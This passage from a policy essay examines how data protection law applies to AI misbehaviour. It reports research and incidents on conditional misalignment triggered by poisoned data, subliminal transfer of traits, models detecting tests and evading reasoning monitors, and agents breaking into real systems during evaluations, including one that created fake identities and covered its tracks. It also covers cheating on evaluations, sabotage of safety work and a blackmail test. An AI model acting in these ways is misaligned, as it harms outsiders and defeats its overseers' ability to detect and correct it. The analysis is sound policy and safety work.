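Mixing the bad examples with good ones is a less reliable remedy. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous. All the poisonous recipes were for fish or seafood. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when he said he was bored on a fishing trip. In a similar test with 20% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but rose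 to 22.3% when the prompt told the model to format its answer like code. Even the classroom dataset made a newer model, GPT-4.1, misbehave when the prompt mentioned educational purposes.

A company that cut the share of bad data from 100% to 20% might therefore test the model, find nothing wrong and release it with a fault that appears only when a customer mentions fish.

### A preference hidden in numbers

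Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect that is even harder to see in the data, called *subliminal learning*. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists.
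4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports one such experiment with a small open model. The model chose cats 3.1% of the time before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats.

Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, whose traits were not harmless like a love of cats. Its student picked up some of the misalignment, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

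A privacy officer searching these lists for names, or a safety team searching them for threats, would find only three-digit numbers. One explanation is that words and numbers are slightly linked inside a model, so making it favor "owl" also makes certain numbers a little more likely. No single list looks odd, but a student model with the same internal links can learn the preference from thousands of them.

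Ordinary sentences can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins rewrote text without changing its meaning. Training student models on the rewrites made them about 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins. The effect was almost as large when the text contradicted that preference. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences also pass between models that process images.

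Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and it often vanished when they changed the student's standing instructions.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) reached a different conclusion after adjusting the training settings for each size of add-on. With 25,800 number lists, a student chose cats 3% of the time when the whole model was trained and 87% of the time with the smallest add-on. Training the whole model could also transfer the preference, but only with far more lists. In this experiment, limiting how much a model could change during training made the hidden influence stronger, even though such a limit might seem like a sensible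 precaution.

These results support minimization in one respect, since the effect was weaker with fewer lists. However, data protection law would not require a developer to use fewer lists of meaningless numbers, and a developer that didn't suspect the teacher would have no reason to.

Recording where data came from looks more useful. The paper on rewritten text suggests tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly. The transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, so the record would also show which students are most at risk. Data protection staff already know how to document a dataset's source, but they would need to record that a model wrote it even when it contains no personal data.

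### What an agent can reach

Minimization is more useful while an agent runs, because a company can control what the agent reads and acts on without understanding why it behaves as it does. The simplest version is to tell the agent to use only what it needs. Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested this with a benchmark called AgentDAM, in which agents carried out tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum, and needed only part of the private information available to them.

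Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all tended to use sensitive details that the task didn't require. Privacy instructions reduced this but didn't stop it. These models are old, and newer ones may do this less, but a company that relies on an agent to leave such details out would still have to measure how often it does.

Access limits don't depend on the agent's restraint. The dental practice's agent can't misuse payment records it can't open, whatever its goal. Suppose a landlord with 400 apartments sets similar limits for an agent that schedules repairs. The agent can read each tenant's address and a description of the fault, but not the rent accounts.

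But the agent can also order parts. It buys 400 new boilers because a tenant wrote that "the heating in this building is terrible". It read only the data it needed, so the landlord complied with minimization. A spending limit would have prevented the purchase. Computer security has a broader principle, *least privilege*, dating from the 1970s, under which each program gets only the powers its job requires, over data or anything else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends it for AI agents, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The centre also advises organizations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who approves its access and who can stop it.

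Data minimization is roughly the part of least privilege that concerns personal data. A company that already limits its agents' access to data for privacy reasons has the staff and software to limit the agents' other powers too.

Less data can also make an agent behave worse. If the landlord's agent can't see that one tenant has a newborn baby, it may schedule her heating repair last. The GDPR doesn't require this outcome, since it allows the landlord to use personal data that the task needs. But a cautious privacy officer may cut too much data, because leaving out a detail rarely leads to a fine.

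### Keeping enough records to find misbehavior

Before a company can correct a model's behavior, someone has to notice it by looking at what the model did, often in conversations full of personal data. But under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, the company may keep such data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of processing it requires.

Finding rare failures takes a lot of records. Suppose the landlord's software supplier has an agent that does something seriously wrong in one of every 100,000 sessions. If the supplier keeps 10,000 sessions, the chance that they include at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. If it keeps a million, it can expect about ten failures and may notice what they have in common. Few testers would think to mention a fishing trip, so records of real use would be especially valuable for finding faults like the one Dubiński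 and colleagues created.

Developers' retention policies vary. When businesses use OpenAI's models through its developer interface, its standard policy has been to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it use the chats for training, and for 30 days if they didn't. When Anthropic's automated checks flag a chat for breaking its usage rules, it can keep the chat for up to two years and the scores from those checks for up to seven.

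Such flags are mainly designed to catch users who misbehave. If a polite user asks whether her refund has gone through and the model falsely says yes, she has broken no rule, so the chat may not be flagged and may be deleted within a month. Customers with the most sensitive data are probably the most likely to ask for no storage at all, so a developer may learn least about its model's mistakes in hospitals and law firms.

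By contrast, the AI Act will require, from December 2027 or later, that providers and users of high-risk systems keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. This does not apply where other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, so a company still has to work out for itself how long it may keep a log that contains personal data.

The conflict is partly avoidable. The GDPR sets no fixed limit of 30 days, and a company can name safety monitoring as a purpose and keep the data that purpose requires. But it is hard to show how much data is required when nobody knows what the next failure will look like, and the GDPR's storage limitation principle is meant to stop companies from keeping data just because they might need it someday.

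The concern behind that rule is justified. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. The order lasted until September and included conversations that users had deleted. Litigants could similarly demand chats that a company keeps for safety.

### More data to test for bias

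Lawmakers have accepted that a company may need more personal data to detect discrimination. An employer that wants to know whether its hiring software rejects Black applicants more often has to know which applicants are Black. Ethnicity is sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, so many employers avoid collecting it and cannot check.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers must restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. *GDPR & AI* called for extending the exception to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the European Commission proposed a similar extension in November 2025.

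The exception is a good model for resolving the conflict because it allows extra data only for a specific test and then requires the provider to delete it. But it covers only bias, and no equivalent provision sets how much data a company may keep to find out whether its agent lies about finished work.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Privacy-preserving analysis can also reduce the conflict. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a Claude model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small and writes a description of each remaining group. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts looked suspicious even though no single conversation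 did.

Clio works on conversations the company still has, so it makes reviewing them less intrusive but doesn't remove the need to store them for a while. It is also better at finding common patterns than rare ones. The rule that drops small groups protects a person with an unusual problem, but could also hide the only three conversations in which an agent deleted someone's files.

Summaries can also lose evidence. If the landlord's agent tells a tenant that it has booked a plumber when it hasn't, a summary might read only "the assistant arranged a repair". To discover the lie, someone has to compare the agent's message with the plumber's calendar, and both contain personal data.

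## Whether an impact assessment can foresee what a model will do

The impact assessment seems to be the easiest data protection tool to apply to model behavior. It makes the company work out what could go wrong before it starts, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading a notice or on how the company words its purpose. But it can cover a risk such as an agent buying 400 boilers only if someone thinks of that risk and the assessment has a place for it.

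### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk processing. It names three cases that always need one: extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A companion chatbot with a million users would almost certainly need a DPIA, because people tell it about their health and their love lives. It is less clear whether the landlord's repair agent, with 400 tenants, would need one.

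The assessment must contain four things:

1. a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate for those purposes
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects
4. the measures the company plans to take against those risks

An impact assessment can cover model behavior as part of its assessment of risks. Britain's ICO reads "rights and freedoms" as all the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, which include life and free expression as well as privacy. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a company must therefore consider any harm its processing may cause. The landlord's assessment could then include the risk that the agent leaves a family without heating in January.

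A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) starts from a description of what happens to data, which limits whom it protects. A risk to any "natural person" can make a DPIA necessary, but the assessment is only required to cover risks to data subjects. If a farmer's AI agent misreads a herbicide label and a neighbor's tomatoes die, the neighbor is not a data subject, so the assessment does not have to cover that harm.

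The description can also stay accurate while the behavior changes. Suppose the landlord's supplier replaces the model behind the agent with a newer one. The agent still reads the same tenants' messages, stores them on the same server and deletes them after the same number of days, so the description doesn't need to change. But the new model may be much quicker to spend money. Gardhouse and colleagues saw much the same problem in using DPIAs for agents. The duty to review the assessment helps only if the landlord notices the change.

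If a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has up to eight weeks to respond, plus six more for complex plans, and it can ban the processing. But the company rates the risk itself, and if it rates the remaining risk as medium, it can launch without consulting the authority.

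### Snap's chatbot

The ICO's investigation of Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, produced an unusually detailed public record of a chatbot's DPIA. On February 27, 2023, Snap gave paying subscribers My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. On April 19 it opened My AI to all of Snapchat's British users, who numbered 21 million a month according to the ICO (2023). In the weeks before this wider release, more than a third of the chatbot's daily British users were aged 13 to 17.

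Snap dated its first DPIA three days before the launch. When the ICO asked for a copy that spring, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". It handed over four versions after a formal demand.

The risk assessment in these versions was a short table of one-word ratings, with no reasons given. Snap did not adequately explain how it used people's messages for advertising or how long it kept them, or adequately describe the sensitive information people were likely to type. It rated the risks as worse for teenagers, but the first two versions listed no extra protection for them. Three versions relied on a warning in the app against sharing confidential information. Snap later moved this warning to a support page without recording why.

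All four versions also recorded that a "high" risk to teenagers remained after the safeguards, and that Snap had "accepted" it. Under Article 36, Snap should then have consulted the ICO, but it did not. In October 2023 the ICO threatened, in a preliminary notice, to stop Snap from processing British users' data for My AI until Snap did a proper assessment.

Snap replied that the "high" risk rating was a mistake. It said its staff had judged the risk to be medium before the launch, but someone recorded this wrongly and nobody noticed the error in the next three versions. A senior executive supported this explanation in a signed witness statement, and the ICO accepted it. But the ICO remarked that the error had gone uncorrected through four rounds of a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

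This is good evidence that a DPIA can be mere paperwork, even if Snap's account is true. The rating for teenagers was the most important entry in the document because it determined whether Snap could launch without asking the regulator. Nobody at Snap relied on the document enough to notice that the entry was wrong. But Snap said that its detailed analysis was in other internal files, so its staff may have thought about the risks more carefully than the DPIA suggests.

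Snap sent the ICO a fifth version of its impact assessment in November 2023, nearly nine months after launching My AI. It traced each message step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It also assessed seven risks, explaining each rating and the alternative safeguards Snap had considered. Two risks were largely about behavior: My AI might give biased, harmful or misleading replies, and teenagers might rely on it so heavily that they became isolated or lonely. The safeguards included telling the model when a user was under 18, making it refuse to write school essays, and letting parents see whether their child used it.

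A DPIA can address a chatbot's behavior even when no data leaks. The ICO was satisfied with the fifth version of the DPIA for My AI and closed the case in May 2024, calling its investigation "a warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024). It made no final finding that the earlier versions had broken the law, and My AI stayed in operation throughout.

The ICO, though, checked whether Snap had considered the risks in enough detail, not how the chatbot behaved. It said several times that it was not endorsing Snap's conclusions, one of which was that people would, if anything, be more careful about what they told My AI than about what they typed into a search engine. The decision reports no test in which the ICO put questions to My AI and counted the harmful replies. The ICO had Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's answers from April to June 2023, but the decision cites it only to show that Snap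 was handling information about users' ethnicity and sexual orientation.

It is also hard to tell whether the case changed what My AI said. Snap had told the ICO in July 2023, before the preliminary notice, that it already sent OpenAI the user's age group. Snap later added a switch that lets parents turn My AI off, which would change what some children see.

### What courts and regulators ask of a DPIA

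In a 2019 case about South Wales Police's use of face recognition, the English High Court set a fairly low standard for DPIAs. It held that an assessment fails if its author starts from something "demonstrably false" or if the work is "clearly lacking". The court accepted the police's assessment, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2020 because the police had wrongly assumed that their use of the cameras respected people's right to privacy. The appeal judges also found that the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. This was the failing closest to model behavior, and the judges dealt with it under equality law.

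Irish regulators have concentrated on whether companies did an assessment at all. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, describes an inquiry by the Data Protection Commission into whether Google had to complete a data protection impact assessment before it trained its language model PaLM 2, and the commission is asking X a similar question about Grok's image editing. Such cases can make a company think about risks earlier, but they don't settle how good its assessment has to be.

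### Assessments that start from the use or the model

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which starts from how an organization will use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or price their life or health insurance. Before first using a system to rank applications for housing benefit, for example, a city would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what the city will do if something goes wrong. The affected people could include an applicant's children, even if the system holds no data about them.

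The city must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, but it does not need approval or have to test the system itself. Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it along with other high-risk rules, and it now applies from December 2, 2027. It would not cover My AI or the hardware store's chatbot, because neither has a high-risk use.

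The developers of the most powerful models also publish risk reports, which start from the model. Anthropic published its second on August 14, 2026, and it runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It estimates the risk of catastrophe from several causes, including a misaligned model acting in a high-stakes setting and AI taking over AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low". The risk report also disclosed a model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

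| | DPIA | Fundamental rights assessment | Frontier risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | First use of certain high-risk systems, mainly by public bodies, lenders and insurers | The developer's own policy, or laws based on computing power and revenue |
| Object | The processing and its risks to data subjects | The planned use and the people it could harm | The model's abilities and conduct, sometimes including use inside the company |
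| Method | Written analysis, with no required test of the model | Written analysis, which may reuse the provider's | Tests, monitoring, staff surveys and written argument |
| Who checks | The company; the regulator if a high risk remains or it investigates | The organization using the system; an authority receives the results | The developer, plus any outsiders it admits |
| Power to stop release | The data protection authority can ban the processing | No approval needed, but authorities can act against dangerous systems | Mainly the developer; in the EU, the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

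The risk report is the best of these at dealing with behavior that involves no personal data, but it can go wrong in the same way as Snap's DPIAs. Snap had relied on a warning that was no longer where its assessment placed it. Anthropic disclosed in August that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on about 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. It had not noticed the gap when it wrote its first risk report in February, which relied on those classifiers. Someone could have found either problem by checking the product.

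Developers also choose which dangers to cover. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes how much Anthropic revealed but criticizes the company for leaving cyberattacks out of its core threat models.

### What 10,000 clean tests can rule out

Testing a model gives an assessor a firmer basis than a rating such as "medium", but it also has limits. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests on an agent that pays household bills, and it never pays the wrong person.

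If an agent passes all 10,000 of a developer's tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^10,000 chance of passing every test, and the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

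If people use the agent 10 million times a day, that rate means 3,000 payments to the wrong person every day. The real number may be zero, but 10,000 tests can't show that. The developer would need about 30 million tests in a row without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one wrong payment a day.

Scale also makes the likelihood ratings in a DPIA misleading. Snap rated the likelihood that My AI would harm teenagers through excessive or unsafe profiling as "remote". The chance of a wrong payment is remote for any one customer of the bill-paying agent, yet wrong payments could affect thousands of customers daily. An assessor who rates a risk as "remote" should say whether the rating applies to one user or to the whole service.

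The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Good testers find failures faster by testing cases likely to cause errors, such as two plumbers with the same name, but this doesn't give a failure rate. The developer could also start with 1% of customers. At the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, those customers would see about 30 wrong payments a day, enough for the company to notice if it is watching. Article 35 requires neither step, but a careful company could include both among its safeguards.

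### Models that recognize tests

More testing helps only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when someone was evaluating it. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). If the bill-paying agent is more careful whenever it detects a test, even 30 million clean tests would measure only how it behaves in tests.

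METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried about the evidence of good behavior in Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary on PulseAugur. It thought that this evidence could be weaker if the model recognized it was being tested. Developers can make tests more realistic or compare the model's behavior in tests with records of real use. The comparison is more convincing, but it is possible only if the developer kept the records.

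A model can also do harm before its release. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. An organization doesn't have to do a fundamental rights assessment until it is about to use a high-risk system for the first time. A company may have to do a DPIA before it trains a model on personal data, but not before a test that nobody expects to involve personal data. The company would have to foresee the break-in to know that it needed a DPIA for the test.

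A developer's own tests can lead it to stop in time. Another issue of *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that, also in August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on the Astra model after its evaluations found large advances in coding and cybersecurity. But an outsider who interpreted the test results differently from OpenAI could not have made that decision.

### Outside assessors

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what outsiders add to a developer's assessment. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from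 one of the indicators. This is consistent with the public wording, but METR suggested that describing the speed-up as about two would have been more informative.

An assessment of a model's behavior goes out of date sooner when models improve faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

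METR had spotted part of the problem in the spring. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. METR also doubted a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence, because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

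METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further than either review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work.

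Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models.

The terms of such reviews have improved quickly. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 for a summary published in September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, drew only on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic did not do so, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

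Six METR staff have much the same access as employees under the arrangement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 15. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can no longer veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

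An embedded assessor might have caught Anthropic's missing filters or Snap's wrong rating, since both errors lasted for months inside the companies. But bank examiners work for the state, which can penalize the bank, whereas METR can't stop a release and has access because Anthropic agreed to it. The ICO, by contrast, could demand every version of Snap's DPIA and threaten to halt the chatbot, but it used those powers to get a better document.

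A data protection authority could combine the two approaches without a new law, at least where a model handles personal data, because the GDPR lets authorities demand information and access a company's data processing equipment. The ICO could have posed as a 13-year-old, asked My AI a few thousand questions about alcohol, sex and loneliness, and required Snap to include the results in its fifth DPIA.

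## Which alignment failures fall outside data protection

A data protection authority can investigate a model only where personal data is involved, and sometimes nobody knows whether any was involved until after the harm. In 2026, AI models broke into real organizations' computers during tests that should have involved only fictional organizations. The models behaved similarly each time, but data protection law clearly covers some of the break-ins and may not cover others.

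### Four break-ins during tests

In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four such cases. In each, a Claude model had to find a secret on a fictional company's network, which is a common way to measure hacking ability. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret, searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, copied some of their chats and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried eight times to end the task, but the command didn't work. It then broke into outside systems and read one person's personal information.

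Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. The fourth model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, also broke into outsiders' systems but stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

The Opus 4.7 case is the easiest to analyze legally. Anthropic has not named the company or its country, so this analysis assumes the company is in the EU. Copying users' email addresses and chats is processing personal data. The company was the controller of its database. Anthropic was arguably the controller of the copies because it set up the test and kept the records, although it never decided to collect anyone's chats.

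Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data secure, so the clearest duty fell on the victim, even before the attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Claude got into the affected organizations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had no obvious reason to do a data protection impact assessment for a test with invented companies.

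The company would probably have to report a breach. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), about the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, confirms that the attacker does not have to be human under either UK or EU law. The company would have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk.

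But the company first has to learn of the incident. The earliest cases in Anthropic's July report dated from April, but Anthropic didn't identify them until July 24. It contacted the organizations three days later, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. It didn't find the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January, until August. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, it would have had no records of the January and April cases to search.

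Stronger passwords might have kept Opus 4.7 out of this company, but they would not have made the model less likely to attack another one. When Anthropic replayed the moment the model discovered the real site, the model took some action against the site in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that the site belonged to a long-established business made almost no difference. A banner saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Data protection law gave Anthropic no reason to write such a note for a test without personal data.

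The same steps give an uncertain answer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic does not mention any personal data in the security company's database. If the database held customers' names, the company might have had to report a breach. If it held only samples of malicious software, the GDPR would not apply to it, even though Mythos 5 would have done the same thing.

Anthropic is nevertheless most concerned about this case. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation and went ahead. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while the original model had clearly recognized this only about 1% of the time.

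A privacy regulator and an alignment researcher would rank the four cases quite differently. The Opus 4.6 case worries Anthropic least, largely because the model tried so often to give up, but it is one of only two cases in which Anthropic reports that a model read people's personal data.

Anthropic believes that cutting the tests off from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all four cases. Its new live monitors also catch such behavior reliably. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behavior, because the monitor also accepted the argument that the model was in a simulation.

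### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

A case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, affected people more directly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

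In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Looking up the maintainers and writing to them involved personal data, but the fake identities did not, because they belonged to no real person. The controller was AISI (strictly, the government department it belongs to), which had set the task and deliberately allowed internet access.

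AISI had more reason than Anthropic to think about outsiders beforehand, because it knew the agent could reach them. A DPIA might have raised the issue if anyone had thought the exercise needed one. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The GDPR's breach rules would probably not require a notice, at least for the maintainers, because their details were presumably public already and no security failure had exposed them. AISI did notify GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to inform the users the model had interacted with, but it is hard to find a duty to do so in those rules.

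Full compliance would not have prevented the attack either. Even if AISI had had a valid legal basis for reading the maintainers' profiles, the model could still have submitted the code. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says "you just don't test without monitoring" and blames the lack of it for this and similar incidents.

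Whether data protection law applies depends on whether a real person is involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October follow-up, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affected the model's behaviour. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its work so far, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

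After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked.

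The exact rates are rough because the replays began when the attack was already under way, and the gap between answers and actions was clear for only three models when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Still, knowing that a real person will suffer may not stop an agent from attacking them. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

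### Trigger and effect for eleven risks

The table applies the trigger and effect questions to these incidents and to other risks. The verdicts concern data protection law only.

| Risk | Does the law apply? | Would compliance help? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked training data | Yes, if the data is about people | Often | A model can't memorize a phone number that the developer left out of its training data. Removing the number later is much less reliable. |
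| False claims about a person | Yes | A little | The accuracy principle covers the claim. But blocking one man's name does not stop the model from inventing crimes for someone else. |
| Sexualized images | Yes, if they show a real person | Yes, if it changes the product | A Dutch court used the GDPR to order changes to Grok. Images of invented people may involve no personal data. |
| Sycophancy and dependence | Usually | Very little | Chats linked to an account are personal data, but a clear notice and a deletion date don't make a chatbot less flattering. |
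| Blackmail using private emails | Yes | Partly | An agent can't exploit messages it can't read, but it may find another way to apply pressure. |
| Gaming of grading | Rarely | No | A program that recognizes its tests and fakes the answers need not contain anyone's data. |
| Deception of developers | Only by chance | No | A false report about finished work is just as false when no personal data is involved. |
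| Unauthorized intrusion | Depends on what the system holds | A little | The victim's security may keep the agent out. The agent's developer may have no data protection duty until the agent reaches someone's data. |
| Help with weapons | Only to the user's own data | No | The user's account is personal data, but instructions for making a weapon are not. |
| Sabotage of safety work | Only by chance | No | An agent can weaken a safety test without using any information about people. |
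| Loss of human control | Only by chance | No | The GDPR doesn't require a developer to make sure that people can correct a model or shut it down. |

Regulators expect developers to check in advance whether data protection law applies to a model that could leak its training data. According to *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), a developer that trains a model on personal data must analyze whether the GDPR covers the model itself. A developer that concludes it does not must be able to show the authority why. Data protection law does not require a similar analysis of whether the model deceives its developer.

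Researchers have observed several of the behaviors that mostly fall outside the law. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. Separately, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging safety research once the sabotage had begun. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warns that models increasingly recognize such tests, so the low rates are only mildly reassuring.

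Help with weapons is also a concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Data protection law affects this risk mainly by limiting how long a developer may keep the conversations it would search to find users seeking this help.

Whether data protection law covers an alignment failure depends on whether the behavior involves an identifiable person's data, and hardly at all on how much harm it could do. Suppose one AI agent wipes a pizza shop's only list of its 40 customers, and another wipes the software that controls a city's water pumps. The first is a personal data breach, though perhaps one too minor to report, while the second may not be a personal data breach even if it leaves 200,000 people without water.

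Data protection law does not cover a behavior just because it is dangerous. Once the law applies, a serious breach is more likely to require a notice, and a grave violation can bring a larger fine.

Large incidents often involve some personal data, because most large systems contain some, and this gives a data protection authority a reason to investigate. But the investigation would focus on how the data was protected, not on why the model misbehaved. If an AI agent wiped a water company's pump software and its engineers' phone numbers, the authority could fine the company for losing the phone numbers, but the agent would be just as likely to wipe the software again.

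### Blackmail with and without private emails

Blackmail is a harder test of this pattern because the harm is serious and the law clearly applies. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it called *agentic misalignment*, where an agent harms the organization it works for to avoid replacement or reach a goal. In one simulation, an agent handled a company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the agent that afternoon and was having an affair.

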